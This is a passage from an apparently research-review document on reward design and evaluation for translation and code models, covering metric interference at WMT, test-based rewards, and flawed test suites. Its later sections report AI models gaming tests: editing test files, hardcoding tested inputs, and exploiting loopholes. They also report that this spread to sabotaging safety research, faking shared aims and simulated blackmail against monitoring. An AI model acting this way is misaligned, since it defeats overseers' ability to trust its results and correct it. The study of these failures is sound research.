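Filtering training data caused milder interference. The team trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the scores of CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. For English–Chinese, the system trained on CometKiwi's selection beat the one trained on random pairs on all nine scores, including BLEU and chrF, so the improvement was probably real. The best filter was much harder to identify, because each of the three QE models gave its highest score to the system trained on its own selection.

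In these experiments, Pombal and colleagues tested decoding and data filtering but not reinforcement learning, and they left preference optimisation to future work. By their definition, a reward counts as indirect use, for which they expected weaker effects. But a reward changes the generator itself, which is how training on a metric came to produce universal translations. The distortion after reinforcement learning could therefore be smaller or much larger than in the table.

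### Correcting the score

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, estimates what score the interfering metric would have given if it had not influenced the translation. When that metric is COMET, the method first scores ordinary translations, from a system that did not use COMET, with COMET and several other metrics. A regression model is then trained to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores, in this case a random forest of 1,000 small decision trees. For the system being evaluated, the prediction replaces the actual COMET score. If a translation gets 90 from COMET, but ordinary translations with similar chrF, xCOMET and MetricX scores get about 86, its adjusted score is about 86.

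The team tested this on 11 language pairs from WMT's 2024 task, in which a version of Tower had used MBR with COMET. The automatic ranking placed it first in all 11, but the human ranking did not. The test measured how well each score reproduced the human comparisons between Tower and the other systems. For each pair of systems, the measure is

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

where each p comes from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. It therefore penalises a metric for being too sure of a difference as well as for getting the order wrong. The strong systems in the last column are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

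| Score | Tower against all systems | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The adjustment made almost no difference over all systems, but gained 0.007 against strong ones. COMET did better than every alternative even though it was used to choose Tower's translations, so switching metrics would not have helped. A variant reached 0.8656 by using only reference-based metrics and learning from all the other systems' translations. But the team found this variant by comparing many versions on the same data, so it needs testing on new data.

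Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the scores MINTADJUST relies on are also distorted, though less than COMET's. They hope that using a varied set of metrics will dilute the biases. The method can't correct an error that all the metrics share.

chrF came last by a wide margin. Pombal and colleagues suggest that word- and character-matching scores may be biased against translations chosen by a learned metric, which would make them too harsh a check.

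### What happened at WMT25

The 2025 task included systems trained on metrics as well as systems that reranked with them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking, AutoRank, might favour systems that rerank their outputs by MBR or quality estimation. AutoRank averages CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and the ratings of two language models that use a prompt called GEMBA. The organisers had hoped that the language models would reduce the bias, but some teams had already used GEMBA as a reward.

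*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human results. The most prominent case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO with xCOMET and GEMBA as rewards. AutoRank put it first in 15 of 16 language pairs, but the human ranking placed it level with the best in only two of those 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was in the top group for 14 pairs. The next table shows several entrants that used metrics or preference tuning. A range means that the human ratings could not separate the systems in those places. The human ranking counts the reference translation as an entrant.

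| Entrant | Methods | Language pair | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | GRPO on metrics | English–Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | GRPO on metrics | English–Estonian | 1 | 5–6 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | GRPO on metrics | English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| CommandA-WMT | preference tuning, MBR | Czech–German | 2 | 8 |
| In2x | MBR | English–Japanese | 2 | 9–16 |
| Laniqo | preference tuning, MBR, QE | English–Italian | 10 | 17–18 |
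| Algharb | preference tuning, MBR, QE | English–Chinese | 4 | 1 |

Algharb is an important exception, since it used the same methods as Laniqo and human raters ranked it first for English–Chinese. Shy-hunyuan-MT was also good, and did best in ten language pairs among openly released models with at most 20 billion parameters. The ratings suggest that automatic scores exaggerated how good these systems were, not that training on metrics ruined them. Kocmi and colleagues say that the choice of rewards may explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop, but a ranking of finished systems can't prove it.

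The largest gap, for Egyptian Arabic, has a different explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores but averaged 3.2 out of 100 with human raters, who gave GPT-4.1 an average of 77.0. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. CometKiwi does not take the requested variety as input, and it gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and GPT-4.1 0.534. ONLINE-B, a commercial translation service, also had a respectable automatic score but averaged 1.7 with human raters. A metric that ignores dialect will produce this kind of gap even if no system was trained on it.

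Comparing a trained system with its starting model gives better evidence about the effect of training. GemTrans is Gemma 3 27B after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Raters judged both models in five language pairs. Lower AutoRank values are better.

| Language pair | AutoRank, Gemma 3 | AutoRank, GemTrans | Human score, Gemma 3 | Human score, GemTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Estonian | 7.6 | 5.1 | 45.9 | 51.7 |
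| Czech–Ukrainian | 5.0 | 4.4 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| English–Russian | 8.9 | 5.1 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Czech–German | 7.2 | 6.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| English–Czech | 9.2 | 5.1 | 75.6 | 73.2 |

AutoRank improved in all five language pairs, and the human score improved in four. The human score fell for English–Czech, the pair with the largest automatic gain. The two models' rank ranges in the human evaluation overlap for every pair except Estonian. GemTrans also used a language model to edit its translations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

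The separate metrics are more informative than their average. For English–Czech, Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET score of any entrant, 0.608, compared with 0.574 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the two language-model judges gave Laniqo 67 and 70, and Gemini 84 and 92. Human raters gave Laniqo 66.1 and Gemini 88.7. In this case, the language-model judges' scores showed a problem that the average partly hid.

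### Language-model judges and WMT26

Such judges are less useful as a check once teams use them to choose their outputs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes an entry that generates a pool of translations for each passage, has language models compare them in pairs, and picks the one with the most votes. In tests on the previous year's data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. But it is direct use of a judge in Pombal and colleagues' sense, so a high rating from a similar judge would be weak evidence that the entry is good.

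A language-model judge may also favor some styles of translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents a judge that works without reference translations. When it ranked the WMT26 entrants, human translations made by editing machine output had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations made from scratch averaged 13.3. The edited translations may simply be more polished. Or the judge may be more lenient toward text that follows the structure of the source, as edited machine translation tends to, and penalize freer wording too heavily. FACET's developers note that only human judgments can decide between these explanations.

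WMT (2026) reduced the role of automatic scores in its 2026 task. In 2025, the organisers used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge, typically about 18 per language pair. In 2026, they planned to have people judge every submission except clearly broken ones, and to publish no automatic ranking in advance. These changes protect systems that metrics underrate and expose those they overrate.

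### Whole documents

Most metrics and human raters score one passage at a time, even when the task is to translate a whole document. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether this method misses inconsistency between passages. They took English–Korean translations by nine WMT25 systems and one human, and made some documents incoherent by taking successive passages from different systems. Korean verbs mark how formal a speaker is being, so switching systems can change the formality abruptly.

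Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ratings using error span annotation, a third of them for passages shown in isolation and the rest with the document in view. They gave coherent documents an average of 86.1 and mixed ones 86.9. All 14 automatic metrics also scored the two kinds as equivalent. The rating form did not cover consistency, but when three readers in a separate test were asked directly which of two versions was the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent one in 87.3% of cases.

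Readers can also use the published scores to compare metrics with the professionals' ratings of coherent documents. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and guessing would put 18 of them in the right order on average.

| Score | Pairs in the same order as the human ratings |
|---|---|
| GEMBA v2, a language-model judge | 32 |
| chrF | 30 |
| MetricX with a reference | 28 |
| xCOMET with a reference | 27 |
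| MetricX without a reference | 23 |
| CometKiwi | 22 |

The two QE models did worst, well behind chrF. The order is much the same when human raters see passages in isolation, with chrF matching their ratings on 33 pairs and CometKiwi on 23.

Interference may be one cause. The three systems with the highest CometKiwi scores, CommandA-WMT, Wenyiil and Yolu, all used MBR, but the translators ranked Yolu eighth of nine. GemTrans scored highest on MetricX without a reference, but the translators ranked it seventh. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and nine systems in one language pair are too few to establish a general ranking of metrics. chrF had also done badly in the comparisons with Tower in 2024. It is useful here because its errors differ from those of the learned metrics, but it would be a poor choice as the only metric.

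### Designing the evaluation

A team that trains on a metric should first list every point where any metric affected the system, whether by filtering data, supplying rewards, or choosing checkpoints or outputs. Those metrics can't measure how much translation quality improved, and neither can similar metrics that share their training data or architecture. Better scores on any of them show only that the optimisation worked.

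The automatic part of the evaluation needs at least two scorers that were not used in training. They should be of different kinds, such as chrF and a language-model judge, with their results reported separately. It also helps to compare the scores sentence by sentence, as Pombal and colleagues did. If the reward rises while the other scores fall in a large share of sentences, and the opposite rarely happens, the average gain in the reward is probably inflated.

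For the main result, professional translators should compare the trained system's output with its starting model's, seeing the source but not knowing which output is which. Both models should use the same decoding method, because otherwise reranking could account for the difference. He et al. compared their trained model with its starting model in this way. Attributing an improvement to a particular reward or check also requires a comparison with a version trained without it.

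A human comparison needs enough sentences to detect a difference between systems. If translators prefer the new system in 60% of the cases where they have a preference, about 190 such cases give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 55%, the same chance requires about 780. Several of the human comparisons described earlier used 100 or 150 sentences, enough to detect only a large difference. To save effort, WMT25 had people rate the half of the test data on which the systems' translations differed most. A team can similarly select sentences on which its reward and the unused scorers disagree, but it also needs a random sample to estimate the average gain.

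The instructions should name the exact language variety, because a translator asked to rate "Arabic" may accept the wrong variety. Errors in names and numbers should be counted separately, since learned metrics have long penalised them too lightly. If the system translates whole documents, the raters should also be asked directly about consistency, such as whether the text reads as the work of one translator.

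## Programs rewarded for passing tests, 2022–2026

Researchers who reward programs have good reason to run them, because text-matching scores such as BLEU work poorly for code. A correct program may look nothing like the reference, and one wrong character can break a program that matches it almost perfectly. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites three earlier studies that found a very low correlation between such scores and whether programs worked.

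### CodeRL's ladder of rewards

Le and colleagues, at Salesforce, trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on problems from programming websites. They ran each program that the model wrote against the problem's unit tests and rewarded it as follows:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Stops with an error while running | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
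| Passes every test | +1.0 |

Almost all of the model's programs failed, so the differences in reward between types of failure mattered. The team subtracted a baseline from each reward: the reward of the program that the model wrote by greedy decoding. If the baseline program crashed, earning −0.6, a program that ran but gave a wrong answer, earning −0.3, ended up with −0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.3, and training made it more likely. Results suffered most when the team left the baseline out.

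To spread the reward over the tokens, the team trained a smaller network, the critic, to predict at every token which of the four outcomes the program would have. The probability it gives to the actual outcome becomes that token's weight. If a program crashes, the largest share of the penalty falls on the tokens where the critic gave a crash the highest probability. The critic's errors can misplace a penalty, but they can't turn it into a reward, because only the result of running the program determines whether the reward is positive or negative.

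CodeRL solved 2.69% of the 5,000 test problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt and 20.98% within a thousand attempts. These figures include the effect of a procedure that tries each program on the examples in the problem statement and then repairs or extends it. When another team reran the released model without this procedure, it solved 1.30% at the first attempt, the same as that team's model with supervised training alone. The procedure may therefore have added more than reinforcement learning did, although the two evaluations may have differed in other ways.

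### What PPOCoder and RLTF added

In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) kept the tiered reward but switched to PPO. Their method, PPOCoder, adds two rewards based on a reference solution, one for the share of its syntactic structure that the program reproduces and one for handling data in the same way. These scores distinguish between programs that all fail, but they share a fault with BLEU, since a correct program that uses a different algorithm loses points. Shojaee and colleagues also replaced CodeRL's supervised term with a KL penalty because they thought that continued training on reference programs encouraged memorisation.

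The team that reran CodeRL was Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*. CodeRL learned from programs collected in advance, whereas RLTF keeps sampling new ones from the current model. It also uses the error message. If Python reports an error on a particular line, a penalty of −0.3 falls on that line alone, but a program that runs out of time is penalised as a whole. Finally, RLTF gives partial credit:

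reward = −0.3 + 1.3 × share of tests passed

A program that passes 15 of 20 tests earns 0.675. Partial credit can also reward luck. If half the tests for a yes-or-no problem expect "yes", a program that always prints "yes" earns 0.35.

RLTF raised the share of APPS problems solved at the first attempt from 1.30% to 1.45%, a gain of seven or eight problems out of 5,000. The share solved within a thousand attempts rose from 17.8% to 19.9%. When the team trained a larger model, fewer of its programs crashed and more passed, but more also ran and gave wrong answers. An error message can locate a crash but not a mistake in the program's logic. RLTF's developers could not rerun PPOCoder on APPS and estimated its scores by scaling published ones, so the comparison between the two methods is uncertain.

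Newer models have since beaten all of these scores. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the three methods solved between 25.7% and 30.4% at the first attempt. By early 2025, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of a slightly different version. Researchers now test leading models on changes to real software projects. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

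### Pass or fail

Later work mostly stopped giving different rewards for different kinds of failure. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares that reward with those of other programs for the same problem. If two programs in a group of eight pass, each gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.58, whether it crashed or failed a single test.

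CodeT5 would have learned very little from this reward. A model that solves 1.3% of problems at the first attempt produces a passing program in at most a tenth of its groups, and GRPO learns nothing from the other groups because every program in them gets the same reward. But if a newer model solves a problem half the time, fewer than one in a hundred of its groups are all passes or all failures. Unlike the ladder, the plain reward also never makes a wrong program more likely just because the alternatives crashed.

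### Tests written by models

Pass-or-fail training needs many problems with good tests, and people had written too few. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 124,000 programming questions and invent around 20 tests for each. Many of the tests were wrong, so the team had a stronger coding model solve each question, deleted every test its program failed, and dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. This left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

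The filter deletes the tests for a question that disagree with one program. If that program is wrong, the filter deletes correct tests and keeps mistaken ones. Even so, when the team used the tests to train a reward model and had it pick the best of 16 programs by Llama 3.1 8B, filtering raised the average benchmark score from 45.2 to 47.7.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three generators by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm that, like GRPO, needs no critic. They compared the pass-or-fail reward with the learned reward model, trained to predict which of two programs passes more tests. The table gives average scores over several coding benchmarks.

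| Starting model | Before | Learned reward | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

For two of the three models, running the tests worked better than using a learned reward that predicts their results. With the learned reward, the base model improved on easier benchmarks but fell from 28.7 to 25.7 on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent competition problems. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking but did not test for it.

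The pass-or-fail reward raised the base model's score on HumanEval Plus, a set of short problems with extra tests, from 53.0 to 78.0 in 80 training steps. But the instruction-tuned version already scored 86.0, and the same training lowered that to 84.8. Much of the base model's gain was probably in skills that ordinary fine-tuning also teaches.

Another way to cope with unreliable tests is to write more of them. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write 200 programs per problem and another write up to 100 tests, then chose the program that passed the most tests. More tests led to better choices, especially on hard problems. The team also trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests by showing it good examples. Selecting programs with CodeRM-8B's tests raised Llama 3 8B's score on HumanEval Plus from 53.6% to 72.0%,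 as much as tests from a model with 70 billion parameters did. The score of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rose from 83.0% to 86.4%. Later work trained test-writing models by reinforcement learning.

CodeRM only chose among finished programs, and wrong tests do less harm to its voting than to a pass-or-fail reward. A correct program that fails one wrong test loses one vote out of a hundred, but under AceCoder's rule it loses the whole reward. If each of 16 tests independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, 56% of questions would have at least one wrong test.

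### Three faults in a test suite

Suppose a generator has to write a function that recognises leap years, and three tests decide its reward:

```python
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The following program stores the three answers:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    answers = {2023: False, 2024: True, 2000: True}
    return answers[year]
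```

A program that handles only the years in the tests earns the full reward but crashes on any other year. Le and colleagues saw this risk in MBPP, where the problem statement includes the tests.

A program with an honest mistake in it can also pass. A function that returns true for every year divisible by four passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. Both programs would fail a test for 1900.

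If the person adding that test believed 1900 was a leap year, the test would be wrong. It would fail a correct program and pass the one that only checks divisibility by four.

A generator that can open the test file can cheat even without either problem. It could change the expected answers, or write a program that behaves differently while the tests are running. Adding more tests to the same file would not prevent this.

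### Tests that miss errors

The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source software, often miss errors. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

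Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, deliberately searched for such gaps by having a model write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, then comparing each patch's behavior with that of the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks, which came from just two projects. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. However, only 21.8% of tasks had a Sonnet 5.5 patch that behaved differently from the official fix on an input mentioned in the problem report.

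Wrong patches get into training data even when developers select only patches that pass their tests. Rajan checked 873 patches selected this way from the training data of an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the problem report. A language model reviewed the patches that differed, judged many of the differences harmless, and classed 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes, though no person checked its verdicts.

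In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training on leaky tests makes a generator worse. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about a hundred generated tests per problem. Both runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward for 400 steps. On new problems, the model trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

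The leaky tests had inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited the programs that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that about half were actually wrong. Their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without making them more common. In the RAFT experiments on translation, by contrast, overrated outputs had multiplied. Zhang's models were small and the training was short, so the share could still grow in a larger or longer run.

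### Tests that are wrong

Mistaken tests are also common. According to Rajan, OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, citing contamination (models may have seen the tasks during training). OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If that estimate covers the tasks behind the 80.3% pass rate, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what a faulty test required, or the test may have been too lenient.

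In reinforcement learning, a wrong test that every program fails only makes that problem useless for training. But suppose seven of the eight programs in a group are correct and fail, and the eighth passes by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer the test expects. The eighth program gets the largest possible advantage, 2.65, and training makes the seven correct programs less likely.

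### How often models game the tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* by using deliberately wrong tests. They took 103 problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and made each impossible, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the model to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Passing therefore meant violating the specification, and they call the pass rate the *cheating rate*.

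GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, but only 2.9% of the time on the single-file LiveCodeBench problems changed the same way. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, it cheated 54% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models cheated most on the tasks that were easiest in their original form.

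Zhong and colleagues sorted the methods into four categories:

- changing the tests
- changing how the program's results compare with other values
- keeping a record of earlier calls, so that the same input can give different answers
- treating the tested inputs as special cases

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds a category for agents that reason about hidden tests or the grading system when deciding what to submit.

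These rates come from impossible tasks, where an honest model can only fail or stop, so they do not show how often models cheat on ordinary work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is closer to ordinary work because its shortcuts are optional. It gives agents machine-learning tasks in which, for example, the training data contains near-copies of the test data. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of reward hacking, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Most of the agents, five out of seven, hacked the reward more than half the time. Language models judged which solutions counted as reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) needs no judge because it plants solutions and readable tests where an agent should not look and records each access. Every recorded hack is therefore real, but the count misses other kinds of hack.

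### From gaming tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to game tests. They trained models by reinforcement learning in coding environments with known loopholes. They gave the models information about the loopholes beforehand, through hints in the instructions or specially written training documents.

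According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to exploit the loopholes and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

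The most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to exploit it, but does not develop the wider misbehaviour. A likely reason is that being rewarded for breaking rules teaches a model something about itself that it would not learn if the same behaviour were permitted.

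Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used GRPO on 103 impossible problems modelled on ImpossibleBench, with hints about two loopholes. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then measured misbehaviour in simulated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for a regulatory violation to expand its own role. Misbehaviour rose as models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting kept it close to the level in those runs.

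They also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than a model that had not read the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other model. A model's stated approval of reward hacking therefore did not reliably predict what it would learn from doing it.

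The models received hints, so the experiments show the effects of test gaming but not how often a model would discover it unaided. In the replication, the tests were wrong for every problem, so only cheating could earn a reward, whereas real training mixes such problems with sound ones. Simulated blackmail may not predict behaviour in real use. Jose and Stastny point out that inoculation can make models learn the exploit faster. Their result supports inoculation, but they cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

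Zhang's experiment suggests a limit to the finding. The incorrect programs that passed the MBPP tests were honest attempts, and Zhang notes that they did not involve the cheating that seems to cause the wider misbehaviour. Weak tests and loopholes may therefore carry different risks, even if they inflate the reward equally.

### Comparing the remedies

Hiding the tests worked best against cheating in ImpossibleBench, cutting the rate to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, probably because tests often settle details that a specification leaves open. Letting the model read the tests but not change them restored those scores. Read-only access reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from treating the tested inputs as special cases.

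Changing the instructions had less predictable effects. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, similar changes lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. *BAITBENCH* also found that warnings about invalid methods did not reliably help.

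Letting the model flag a task for human attention and end the attempt helped more. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Zhong and colleagues tested these changes on finished models. During training, an instruction not to cheat doesn't change the reward, so a program that cheats and passes still earns 1. Flagging a bad task earns 0, like any failure, unless the developer adds a reward for it. Developers who use inoculation prompting expect the model to cheat in training and try to keep it from cheating elsewhere. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with a description of the loophole in their instructions exploited it almost every time, and almost never did so once the researchers removed the description. A model trained this way might still cheat if a user's instructions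 resembled the training ones.

A second model can also check for cheating, but not reliably. Language models caught 86–89% of the cheating attempts on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. They missed some programs because the model that wrote them had presented the wrong behaviour as compatibility with older software.

Closing a loophole removes the reward for exploiting it, but developers can only close loopholes that someone has found. Jose and Stastny's models showed no comparable rise in misbehaviour when trained in a version of the environment with the known loopholes patched.

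Stronger tests removed the inflated reward in Zhang's experiment, although the generator gained little, but they don't stop a generator from editing the test file. Writing tests automatically can also introduce errors. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote failed on the official fix, so using them unchecked would have penalised correct programs. After Rajan discarded those tests, a language model judged whether the rest blocked a bad patch and was wrong in 16 of 42 cases. Running each test on both the official fix and the bad patch shows whether the test accepts the fix and rejects the patch. For 324 wrong fixes in one training set, this procedure produced 290 working tests.

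## Unit tests rewarded for good form, 2023–2024

Rewards such as CodeRL's depend on running a program against good tests. When a model's task is to write the tests, the reward can take less computation, because a computer can check a test's form without running anything. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, called this approach RLSQM, for Reinforcement Learning from Static Quality Metrics, where *static* means measured without executing the code. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) revised the work under the same title, measured more properties and named a different model as the best.

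The team wanted tests that follow good practice and contain few test smells. The term "test smell" dates from 2001. In *Exploring Test Smells Across Programming Languages*, Silva, Bezerra and colleagues (2026) found 213 different smells in 117 papers. Examples include the *magic number*, an unexplained number in a test, and *assertion roulette*, a series of assertions without messages, so that it is hard to tell which one failed. A test with smells may still work perfectly. The case for removing them is that people have to read and update tests for as long as the software is in use.

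### What the base model wrote

Codex Cushman, an early OpenAI code model with 12 billion parameters, generated the tests. Steenhoek and colleagues collected 62,103 methods from 82 open-source C# projects, choosing only methods that already had developer-written tests. Each prompt contained the method to be tested and its surrounding code, followed by the first line of a test for Codex to complete. Codex generated 100 tests per method, more than six million in all.

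| Property | Share of Codex's tests |
|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 83.49% |
| Contains an assertion | 69.18% |
| Calls the focal method | 63.44% |
| Contains a comment | 20.71% |
| Has a descriptive name | 12.70% |
| Assertion roulette | 18.11% |
| Magic number | 17.78% |
| Conditional logic or exception handling | 2.31% |
| Repeated assertion | 2.26% |
| Empty test | 0.34% |

About one test in six was not valid C# and so did not parse. Codex tended to repeat assertions or comments until it reached its 512-token limit, which left the test unfinished. When a test does not parse, the team's analyser marks every other property as absent, so these failures account for more than half of the missing assertions.

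The team chose six properties to improve: assertions, focal calls, comments, descriptive names, no repeated assertions, and no conditional logic or exception handling. It left out the two most common smells, magic numbers and assertion roulette, because developers in an earlier survey had considered them minor. In that survey, 19.4% of responses rated the impact of conditional logic on maintainability as very high, compared with 5.0% for magic numbers and 2.1% for assertion roulette. Such ratings vary widely between surveys. Silva and colleagues found that one smell, the test that checks too many things, was rated "highly harmful" in one study and "not harmful" in another.

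The two smells the team chose each occurred in only about 2% of tests, so there was little room for improvement. Empty tests were even rarer, and the team left them out of the reward.

A smell can also mean different things in different languages. *Using Large Language Models to Generate JUnit Tests* (2023) examined Codex on Java projects and found exception handling in 20.7% of its tests. The figure for C# was 2.6%. Steenhoek and colleagues think the figures differ because a Java program won't compile if it leaves certain exceptions unhandled. A reward that penalised exception handling in Java might therefore discourage code that helps a test compile.

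### From a static analyser to a reward

RLSQM starts with the analyser, a program that parses each test into a tree of statements and expressions and searches the tree for the chosen properties.

The team first used the analyser to select tests that parsed, contained an assertion, called the focal method and had neither of the two smells, then used these tests for supervised fine-tuning of Codex. Also requiring comments and descriptive names made the training set 50 times smaller. A model trained on the smaller set improved on comments and names but got worse on the other five measures, including syntax, so the team dropped both requirements from the filter.

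The team then trained a reward model on 10,000 tests to predict the reward that the analyser would give. The model was a copy of the fine-tuned Codex with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Because most tests had the same properties, the team balanced the sample to include enough of the rarer cases.

Finally, PPO trained the generator on 1,000 focal methods to raise the predicted reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The reward model learned to predict the following values:

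| Test | Reward for one property | Reward for two properties |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | −1 | −1 |
| Parses, has no rewarded property | 0 | 0 |
| Parses, has one | 1 | 1 |
| Parses, has both | – | 2 |

For a smell, the rewarded property is its absence. With three or four properties the points add up in the same way.

### One test, scored by hand

Suppose the focal method is a C# version of the `median` function described earlier, and the generator writes this test:

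```csharp
[TestMethod]
public void TestMedian()
{
    var values = new[] { 4, 1, 3, 2 };
    var result = Stats.Median(values);
    if (result > 0)
    {
        Assert.AreEqual(2.5, result);
    }
}
```

The test parses, contains an assertion, calls `Median` and repeats no assertion, which earns three points. It also contains an `if`, so it misses the fourth. This smell is a real weakness here, because if `Median` wrongly returned 0, the test would skip its only check and pass.

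The next table shows how the score changes if the generator alters the test.

| Version of the test | Assertion | Focal call | No repeated assertion | No conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Without the `if` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Without the `if`, expecting 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Without the `if`, `values` misspelled in the call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
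| Nothing between the outer braces | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Final brace missing | – | – | – | – | −1 |

The third version would fail on a correct program, and the fourth would not compile, but both earn full marks. The empty test earns half marks, since a test with no code has no smells. If the reward were only for avoiding repeated assertions, the empty test would earn the maximum.

### A proxy for a proxy

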